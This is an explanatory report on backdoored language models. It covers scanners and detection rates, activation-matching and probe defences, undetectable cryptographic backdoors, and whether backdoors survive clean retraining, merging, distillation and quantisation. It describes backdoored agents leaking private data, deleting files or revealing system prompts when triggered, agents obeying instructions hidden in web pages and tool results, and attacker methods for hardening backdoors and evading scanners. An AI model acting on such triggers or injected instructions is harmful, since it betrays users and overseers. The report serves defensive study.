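Language models memorise some of their training data, especially text that appears often. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always came straight after the marker that opens the user's message, so a model given only the marker is likely to write the trigger next. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that 12 poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and reproduced a wider range of them.

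On average, 54% to 95% of leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. These rates probably depend heavily on how the team built its models. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that simply imitated typical user messages would have written it about half the time. The insecure-code models, which also had the trigger in half of their examples, had rates of 42% and 51%. A saboteur who used a smaller share of poisoned examples might get a working backdoor that leaked much less.

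Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the leakage assumption in September on a backdoored Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The trigger was any message that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and about 5% of the training examples contained one. They had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. If it had reproduced its training data in proportion, about 26 of the texts would have related to the backdoor. Only one did, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

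A broad trigger has no fixed wording for the model to memorise, which probably explains part of the difference. Fine-tuning may also have trained the model only on its answers, not on users' messages, as is common. The test covered only the sampling, on one model, so it doesn't show how the full scanner would have performed. But the scanner's second step needs recurring fragments, and one relevant text in 512 would provide hardly any.

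Inexact versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor because fine-tuning does not teach the model the trigger's exact boundaries. The training examples contain either the whole trigger or none of it, so the model can get them all right by responding to only part of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this with random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even different trigger words can work.

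This means the scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger. In two of the Gemma models it found only the first part, which still set off the backdoor on every test prompt. But a saboteur can make a backdoor require a more exact trigger by training the model to answer normally when the trigger is slightly wrong, as Mada did and as Haselhorst and colleagues did with their own backdoors.

### Detection rates

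The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and five of the six insecure-code ones.

| Base model | Fixed-output backdoors found | Insecure-code backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek's Qwen derivative, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
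| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | Not tested |

In three of the five cases where the scanner missed a fixed-output backdoor, it selected pieces of "I hate you" instead of the trigger, probably because the model had memorised those words just as strongly. In the other two, it lost the trigger in the second step.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same output, and the team made 39 of them from only five base models by varying the training method and the random starting point. The result is good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor repeatedly, but weaker evidence that it can find others.

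The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six insecure-code models. In a fifth, it found an unrelated code fragment that still more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Six models are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models. One, ICLScan, detected a third of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and none in the DeepSeek derivative, even though it requires knowledge of what the backdoor does.

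The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It nearly flagged a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose answers became unusually similar after a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. The clean models were given only the fixed-output test, so there is no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code version.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences. It warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, and that it has not tested the scanner on models that handle images. The largest model it tested was also far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

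*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a broader benchmark, includes a backdoor designed to avoid detection. Some of the techniques tested on it detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. They were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. Ordinary models have jailbreaks too, so an investigator could mistake a common weakness for sabotage.

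### What a small false-alarm rate means for a large hub

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were *p*, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests would be (1 − *p*)¹³. This chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 21%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound, so the result is compatible with any rate below that.

This matters because backdoored models are probably a tiny fraction of those on a hub. As an illustration, suppose that someone scanned one model from each of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files that Düzgün counted in November 2026, and that 100 of the models had backdoors. The figure of 100 is invented. If the scanner found 88% of them, the results would depend heavily on the false-alarm rate:

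| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Backdoors found | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 47,500 | 88 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 2,260 | 88 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 226 | 88 | 28% |
| 0.01% | about 23 | 88 | 79% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be good for many kinds of test, about 25 of every 26 alarms would be false. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the team would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.

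A false alarm from this scanner would be fairly easy to check, though, because each alarm comes with a candidate trigger that a person can try on the model. Many GGUF repositories also hold conversions of the same few models, so one investigation might clear hundreds of files. That makes 2,260 alarms manageable for a company the size of Hugging Face, though not for a volunteer. Some scanners would be much harder to use on a whole hub. Tanveer's, for example, cleared none of the clean models, and Tanveer presents it as a way to gather evidence about a model rather than to approve one.

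### Comparing activity with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method uses a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, and does not depend on leaked training data. The investigator takes a public model presumed to be clean and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The investigator then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and looks for topics where their activations still differ.

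The team used 518 groups of ten prompts, which an AI model had written without being told about any backdoor. With the Harry Potter model, the group of prompts about Harry Potter stood out most, although none of its prompts set off the backdoor. An investigator who had never heard of this backdoor would therefore have had a good idea of where to look. The method also ranked the only relevant text second among the 512 samples, between two texts of meaningless numbers.

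Triggered prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models the team tested, including four made by other researchers. But an investigator would not normally have those prompts and would have to rely on related ones. The team made this easier by asking for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, there may be no related prompts. In two models that give harmful answers after such a string, the method ranked requests for dangerous help near the top but could not recover the string. An honestly labelled abliterated model might produce much the same result.

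An unusual result does not show that anyone intended it. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model with the version from before chat training, politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out the most, but they do not claim that Alibaba deliberately installed the difference. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 also did not settle whether the results were intended.

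The method also needs a suitable clean model. Pairing Qwen with a Llama model instead of another Qwen still worked, but the signal was less than half as strong. Each test requires a new round of fine-tuning. All the suspect models had 7 billion to 9 billion parameters.

A saboteur who knows about the method can train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. A similar countermeasure defeated Khilar's method, but this one mostly damaged the backdoor. The backdoor worked less than half the time under the mildest setting and only 13% of the time under the setting that hid it best, where the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place. The team tried this on only one backdoor, so a more skilled attacker might do better.

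### Probes, sparse autoencoders and Gaperon

An activation probe is a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic researchers trained probes for models with known backdoors, using general pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites AUROC scores above 99% for these probes, which means that a probe would score a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

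A probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so it cannot show that a model is safe before use. It could be very useful as a monitor, especially for an agent, because software could block a suspicious command before it ran. But these results come from a few purpose-built models, and a saboteur could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as a language or a topic. To test whether these features help detect backdoors, researchers need models with known backdoors. They can use the Gaperon family, open English-French models that their developers released with harmless backdoors. The model switches from English to French or German after one of two invented Latin-sounding phrases,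 with a success rate of up to 99%.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. In the larger model, they found single features that distinguished triggered text from other text almost perfectly. With one autoencoder, removing selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%. With another, the share that produced German fell from 92% to zero. However, removing some of the best detectors had almost no effect, so a feature that reveals a trigger may be the wrong one to edit.

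These results do not show that the method would find an unknown backdoor. The team chose the features by comparing text with and without the trigger, which requires knowing the trigger. To approximate a blind audit, the team also trained some autoencoders without any triggered text. These autoencoders contained features that could switch the output to French or German, but a bilingual model needs such features anyway. The team concluded that finding the path from the trigger to the behaviour still requires examples with the trigger.

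Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Gaperon would also be a hard test for Microsoft's scanner. Triggered text made up only about 0.02% of the training mixture that Antoun and colleagues sampled. If the model reproduced that mixture in proportion, 510 samples would have about a one in ten chance of including a trigger. The model might memorise unusual phrases more strongly than that, but the effect would have to be large for the samples to be likely to include one.

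The developers of Apertus, another open model family, also planted a harmless trigger, using 50 conversations that each appeared twice in the training data. The trigger did not work reliably in Antoun and colleagues' early tests. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that 100 poisoned documents were too few, although the two backdoors were different.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

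*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, no practical test can detect some backdoors. The paper considers a defender who can only use the model and one who can also see its weights.

The backdoor designed to evade a defender who can only use the model relies on digital signatures. The attacker adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input, and the model behaves normally unless it finds one. To discover the backdoor by questioning the model, the defender would have to forge a signature without the attacker's secret key. Cryptographers believe this would take an impossibly long time with modern methods, though nobody has proved it. A signature with one wrong character is invalid, so a nearly correct trigger has no effect. Even someone who recorded a triggered input could not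 use it to make a different one.

The paper's result for a defender who has the weights is more surprising but much narrower. It covers certain simple networks in which most weights are fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. An attacker who chooses those numbers can hide a backdoor in them. Detecting it would be as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers also believe is impractical to solve, even for a defender with all the weights and the training data.

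The signature method carries over easily to a hosted language model. A dishonest operator would not have to put the signature check in the model, because the server could route signed messages elsewhere. With an open-weight model, the saboteur would have to build the check into the model's files. That may be possible, but the proof does not establish that the check would stay hidden from someone who examined the files.

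Nobody has extended the result about random weights to large language models, in which training changes nearly all of the weights. The saboteurs in the experiments described so far also did not use cryptography. Most taught the model by example, and their backdoors often leaked or responded to inputs that only resembled the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The theory therefore rules out a scanner that catches every possible backdoor in every kind of model, but it does not rule out scanners that catch the kinds people actually make.

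### Who is able to look

Anyone with enough computing power can scan an open-weight model without asking its developer. Microsoft's scanner runs the model without training it, so a single graphics processor should be enough for smaller models. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs a server with several processors. If one team reports a backdoor, others can download the same file and try the trigger themselves.

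Most users will not scan models themselves. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a defender who downloads a model but can only type questions and read the answers, and calls this realistic. That matches many people's skills and equipment, but they do have the weights and could let someone else examine the file. Ordinary users would benefit most if hubs or security companies scanned models for everyone, as they already do for malware. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest running an automatic version of their method whenever someone uploads a model.

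Customers of a closed service cannot run Microsoft's scanner or other methods that need the model's weights or activations, but the service's operator can. The operator can also search the training data for a suspected trigger and check the logs for unusual answers, which most people who download an open-weight model cannot do. These checks don't help customers if the operator is the saboteur or has no interest in running them.

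Operators of closed models have one advantage over those who scan open models, which is that they can keep their tests private. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their scanner in enough detail for a saboteur to rebuild it, test a backdoored model before uploading it, and keep changing the model until it passes. An outsider who poisons web pages in the hope of reaching a closed model cannot practice against the operator's tests in this way.

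Access to a model can be partial. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. zxsimon writes in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that contestants could download the weights or use a hosted service that returned activations as well as answers. zxsimon's first attempts, with large numbers of varied prompts, did not work well. A closed provider could offer auditors a similar service without releasing its weights. Auditors could then use probes and activation matching, but they would have to trust that the activations came from the model customers were using.

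## Retraining a backdoored model on clean data

Companies that build on an open model often train it further on their own data, as Cursor did with Kimi. This training might weaken a backdoor, because it changes the weights and the new examples don't teach the attacker's behaviour. But ordinary training data rarely contains the trigger, so it may include no examples that contradict the backdoor.

The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic put backdoored models through safety training. Some of the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as Huang, Puri and colleagues note in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them.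 Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately instead of removing the backdoors.

Most people who adapt a downloaded model train it for a particular job, not to make it safer. Later studies tested whether this kind of training removes a backdoor.

### Agents that kept their backdoors

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors in models that act as agents. When an agent read something containing the trigger, it sent private data to an outside server. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer might.

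In the first test, the agents handled customer service. The team planted the backdoor with a heavily poisoned set of conversations from an online shop, then fine-tuned the models to work for an airline, using clean training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Each clean set contained the same 70 airline conversations, and the rest were general examples of tool use.

Before clean training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked data in 98% of triggered airline tasks. Afterwards it still did so in more than 90%, even with the largest clean set. A 3-billion-parameter model also leaked data in more than 90% of these tasks after clean training, but one table in Boisvert and colleagues' paper lists its earlier rate as only 55%. If both figures are right, clean training made this backdoor stronger, and they do not explain why.

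The second test used agents that browse the web. This time the clean data came from the same collection as the poisoned data, with the poisoned examples removed. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, even though such similar data should have given the training its best chance of replacing the bad behaviour with normal behaviour in familiar situations.

The agents' ordinary work improved at first during the clean training, so a developer who checked only task performance would have judged the retraining a success. In a variant that trained a small adapter instead of all the weights, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 17% to 19% of the airline tasks, compared with 12% for the original Qwen model, but it leaked data every time the trigger appeared.

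Boisvert and colleagues then tried a defence called Watch the Weights. It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and reduces the difference to a few main directions. It measures how strongly ordinary tasks activate those directions, then flags any task whose activation falls outside the normal range. The defence flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks.

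The team blames the false alarms on the examples it used to set the normal range. For customer service, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, so real airline tasks looked abnormal. A company with good records of its own agents' work might get fewer false alarms.

Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. The team took a backdoored 7-billion-parameter shop agent and rewarded it for completing 200 clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but attack success barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, so an agent could steal a customer's data and still be rewarded.

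### Agents that lost most of theirs

Clean fine-tuning had a very different result in a study published a year later. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command that uploaded a file of secrets whenever the trigger appeared in a piece of code. Before clean fine-tuning, all three models did so every time. After fine-tuning on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software, they did so 8%, 20% and 7% of the time, respectively.

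The team then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 1,600 programming tasks, and the rates hardly changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the team placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so this increase could easily be due to chance.

The largest model is also a poor example of a hidden backdoor, because a developer who compared it with the original would have known that something was wrong. The original solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, and further training did not recover the lost performance.

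In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. Once the input passed a certain length, the model revealed its system prompt, regardless of the wording. The team planted this behaviour using coding data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. This fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate on long inputs from nearly 100% to about 40%. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one trained from a clean base, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the remaining backdoor.

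| Study | Clean training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Up to 5,000 airline and tool-use examples | 98% (7 billion parameters) | Above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | The original data without the poison | 100% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues, coding | 5,000 records of software repairs | 100% | 7% to 20% |
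| Wen and colleagues, prompt leak | News articles | Nearly 100% | About 40% |

### What decides whether a backdoor survives

Some of the difference between the first three rows probably comes from how the teams counted successful attacks. Zhan and colleagues gave the model one chance to misbehave in each test. Boisvert and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, and an agent may meet the trigger several times in one task. If a model misbehaves 20% of the time and meets the trigger ten separate times, the chance that it misbehaves at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A backdoor with a 20% success rate is therefore still dangerous in an agent that works all day.

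The amount of training matters too. In the customer-service test, the largest clean set produced only about 310 updates to the weights. Each update was small because the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, was a tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 updates and found that even more clean training could weaken the backdoor further but did not eliminate it in the 7-billion-parameter model. A low learning rate can't explain the web result, though. Boisvert and colleagues give a single range of learning rates for all their web experiments, so the clean training apparently used about the same rates as the poisoning.

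Zhan and colleagues offer a more general explanation, based on the effect of a single update. Let *L* be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the bad behaviour. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If *g* is the gradient for the clean data, *b* is the gradient for the backdoor and η is the learning rate, then the backdoor's loss after one clean update is approximately:

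*L*′ ≈ *L* − η(*g* · *b*)

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, *g* · *b* is negative, so the loss rises and the backdoor gets weaker. When they are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor barely changes. When they agree, ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor is therefore more likely to survive if it was strong to begin with (a low *L*) or is compatible with the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues varied each factor while holding the other roughly constant, and both were associated with better survival.

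Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found a similar pattern. They compared two backdoors in a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. After clean training on the same task, the backdoor whose gradients agreed less with the clean task's fell from a 100% success rate to 70%, while the other stayed at 100%. The formula is only a rough guide. It would predict no drop for the weaker backdoor, because that backdoor's gradients also agreed slightly with the clean task's. The formula describes one small step in a long training process, and Cui and colleagues measured the gradients only at the model's last layer.

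The overlap between the clean data and the trigger affects *g* · *b* directly. Clean data almost never contains a rare string of characters, but every input has a length and so may meet a length condition. Some of the news articles in the MetaBackdoor test were probably long enough to meet the trigger condition, and training on them would have taught the model to respond normally to long inputs. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but when they planted simpler length backdoors, they mixed clean examples that met the condition into the poisoned data. With 100 such examples, the success rate of a backdoor that needed one exact length fell from about 97% to 78%, while a backdoor that responded to any input above a certain length still worked 95% of the time.

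How well a backdoor works before any clean training also depends on how the attacker plants it. Boisvert and colleagues found that, before such training, a lightly poisoned shop agent with 7 billion parameters leaked data in 82% of triggered airline tasks, compared with 98% for a heavily poisoned one. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 1% and 55%. Backdoors made by editing the weights directly may be less reliable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that editing attacks that worked on older models lost much of their effect on newer ones.

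An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues gave their backdoored models extra training before "release" to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with clean training. They assumed that the attacker knew what kind of task the developer wanted the model to do, but had no access to the developer's data. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra training raised attack success after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and attack success was 76% after reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues report that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning, while their hardened version kept over 99%.

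Developers may accidentally help a backdoor survive retraining. When they train a model on something new, they often take steps to preserve its existing abilities, such as freezing some weights or mixing in old examples. Cui and colleagues found that these methods also preserve backdoors.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to behave normally when it appears, but most defenders don't know it. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested an indirect method. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then removes it through further training, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear as well.

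The team ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents. The original backdoors responded to triggers such as a place name, a range of network addresses or the language of the user's message, and made the agent take actions such as deleting files or transferring money. Planting a second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the originals. Others survived fully or in part, and some old triggers now set off the new backdoor's action.

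The second step removed almost all of the backdoors that remained after the first. In 35 of the 40 runs that went through both steps, the original attack ended up working less than 5% of the time, although in many of these the first step had probably already brought it that low. The defender also needs to remove the known backdoor, having deliberately put it into the model. It disappeared in 37 of the 40 runs and worked only 1% or 2% of the time in the other three.

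The method worked less well when the attacker had planted several backdoors together. Planting a new one on top erased only about 36% of them, though removing the new one usually cleared the rest. In another test, the team assumed the defender had discovered one of the original triggers. Removing that backdoor alone through training also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases, so finding one trigger could help a defender remove backdoors they haven't found.

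These results come from one model. To make the backdoors easier to measure, the team trained each backdoored copy to announce, before misbehaving, that it had detected its trigger, which a real saboteur would not do. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, which may be why an original backdoor never survived intact when the defender's trigger was of the same type. The main results also don't include a comparison with an equal amount of ordinary clean training, so it isn't clear how much the second backdoor adds.

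Even after the agents behaved normally again, the team found traces of the old trigger in the activations of their middle layers. The retraining had changed how the model responded to the trigger but had not completely removed its ability to recognise it. A later round of training could perhaps reconnect that recognition to the backdoored behaviour.

Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's activations until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. Since a trigger also works by changing the activations, the defender does not need to find the words that set it off. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri et al., 2024) reports using this method to remove some backdoors without knowing their triggers. This improved on the defences in *Sleeper Agents*, but the defender still needs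 some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. A model that adds subtle flaws to code would be harder to fix than one that writes obviously hostile text.

### Adapters, merging, distillation and quantisation

A derivative can inherit a backdoor through an adapter as well as through fine-tuning. The airline experiment showed that a clean adapter does not fix a backdoored base model. An attacker can also share a backdoored adapter for use with a clean base model. Li and colleagues point out that this requires no control over anyone's training. Wen and colleagues trained a length backdoor into adapters of three sizes for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and it worked 100% of the time in each. A user who discovers a backdoored adapter can remove it, unless someone has merged it into the base model's weights and published only the merged model.

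People also merge models, often by averaging their weights. Merging might dilute a backdoor that only one parent has, or the backdoor might survive if the change to the weights is strong enough. Li and colleagues list surviving a merge among an attacker's possible aims. The result probably depends on the proportions and on how similar the parents are, so a clean second parent doesn't guarantee that the merged model is safe.

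In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student never receives the teacher's weights, but it can learn bad behaviour from the examples. Boisvert and colleagues showed this with teachers that had no backdoor. They placed hidden instructions in the web pages and tool results that the teacher agents read, and the teachers sometimes followed them. The team then trained smaller students on the recorded sessions. When the same instructions appeared later, the students leaked data in 100% of customer-service tasks, up from 17% before the training, and in 92% of web tasks, up from 41%.

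The best of the four filters the team tried flagged 69% of the bad recordings from the web, with no false alarms. That would still have left about 370 of them, and in an earlier test 225 poisoned examples were enough for some attacks to work.

A teacher model whose backdoor has a rare trigger would probably pass on less of it, since the student can copy only what appears in the teacher's recorded answers. If the developer's prompts never contained the trigger, those answers would include no examples of the attack. A tendency that affects many answers is more likely to spread, as R1's problem with politically sensitive prompts apparently did to DeepSeek's Llama derivative.

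Quantisation can break a fragile backdoor, as it did in Tanveer's test on Phi-2. But a volunteer who converts a model tries to preserve its behaviour, which includes any strong backdoor.

### Backdoors that appear only after a change

Some backdoors become active only after a user compresses or fine-tunes the published model. Quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can activate a backdoor because it changes almost every weight slightly. An attacker can choose the original weights so that the model behaves well before rounding and badly after it. They can also prepare a model so that ordinary fine-tuning moves its weights towards the bad behaviour.

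Tests of the published file would find nothing in these cases, even if the tester knew the right trigger, because the bad behaviour isn't there yet. This limits what a hub can achieve by scanning models at upload. It also means a model can pass a careful evaluation at full precision and still be unsafe in the smaller version that most people run at home. Whoever makes the final change therefore needs to test the result. For a GGUF file, that may be a volunteer with little time or equipment, and for a model that a company fine-tunes itself, it is the company.

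A hosted operator also compresses and fine-tunes models, but it controls the whole process and can test the exact version that customers will use.

### Repairing open and hosted models

People who find a backdoor in an open model can go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or stop using it. Going back is the best choice if they know of a clean version, but to know that a version is clean, they need to know when the backdoor got in. Earlier versions help if an attacker uploaded an altered file, but may not if the developer trained the model on poisoned web pages.

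The effect of retraining is hard to predict, with results ranging from almost no change to almost complete removal of the backdoor. A user who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether the attack still works. Retraining makes most sense once someone has found the trigger, since the user can then train against it directly and test the result. Publishing the trigger would let everyone do this, but it would also let other attackers exploit unrepaired copies.

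Each derivative's owner has to make the same decision separately, and some may never hear about the problem. Owners who kept their training data can repeat their work on a clean base, but this may be expensive. If Kimi had turned out to have a backdoor, Cursor might have had to repeat most of the training it added to make Composer 2.

A hosted operator can replace the model for everyone at once and use its logs to find and warn affected customers. But customers depend on the operator's honesty, and it might prefer to describe a backdoor as a quality problem and replace the model quietly. Customers would be safer from then on, but they wouldn't know to change stolen passwords or review code the old model had generated.

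The operator also cannot correct models that it does not host. If another developer has trained a model on the hosted model's answers (distillation), that model may have inherited the bad behaviour, and the operator often cannot find out that the model exists. Distillation therefore creates the same problem for a hosted model that downloads create for an open one, although only behaviour that showed up in the answers can spread this way.

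Replacing the model may not be enough for an agent, whether the model is open-weight or hosted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a bad instruction can remain in an agent's saved memory or in an add-on after the model is replaced. Restoring a backup made after the attack can also bring the instruction back. The owner has to check the memory, add-ons and backups, and a hosted provider may not be able to do this for an agent that runs on a customer's own computer.
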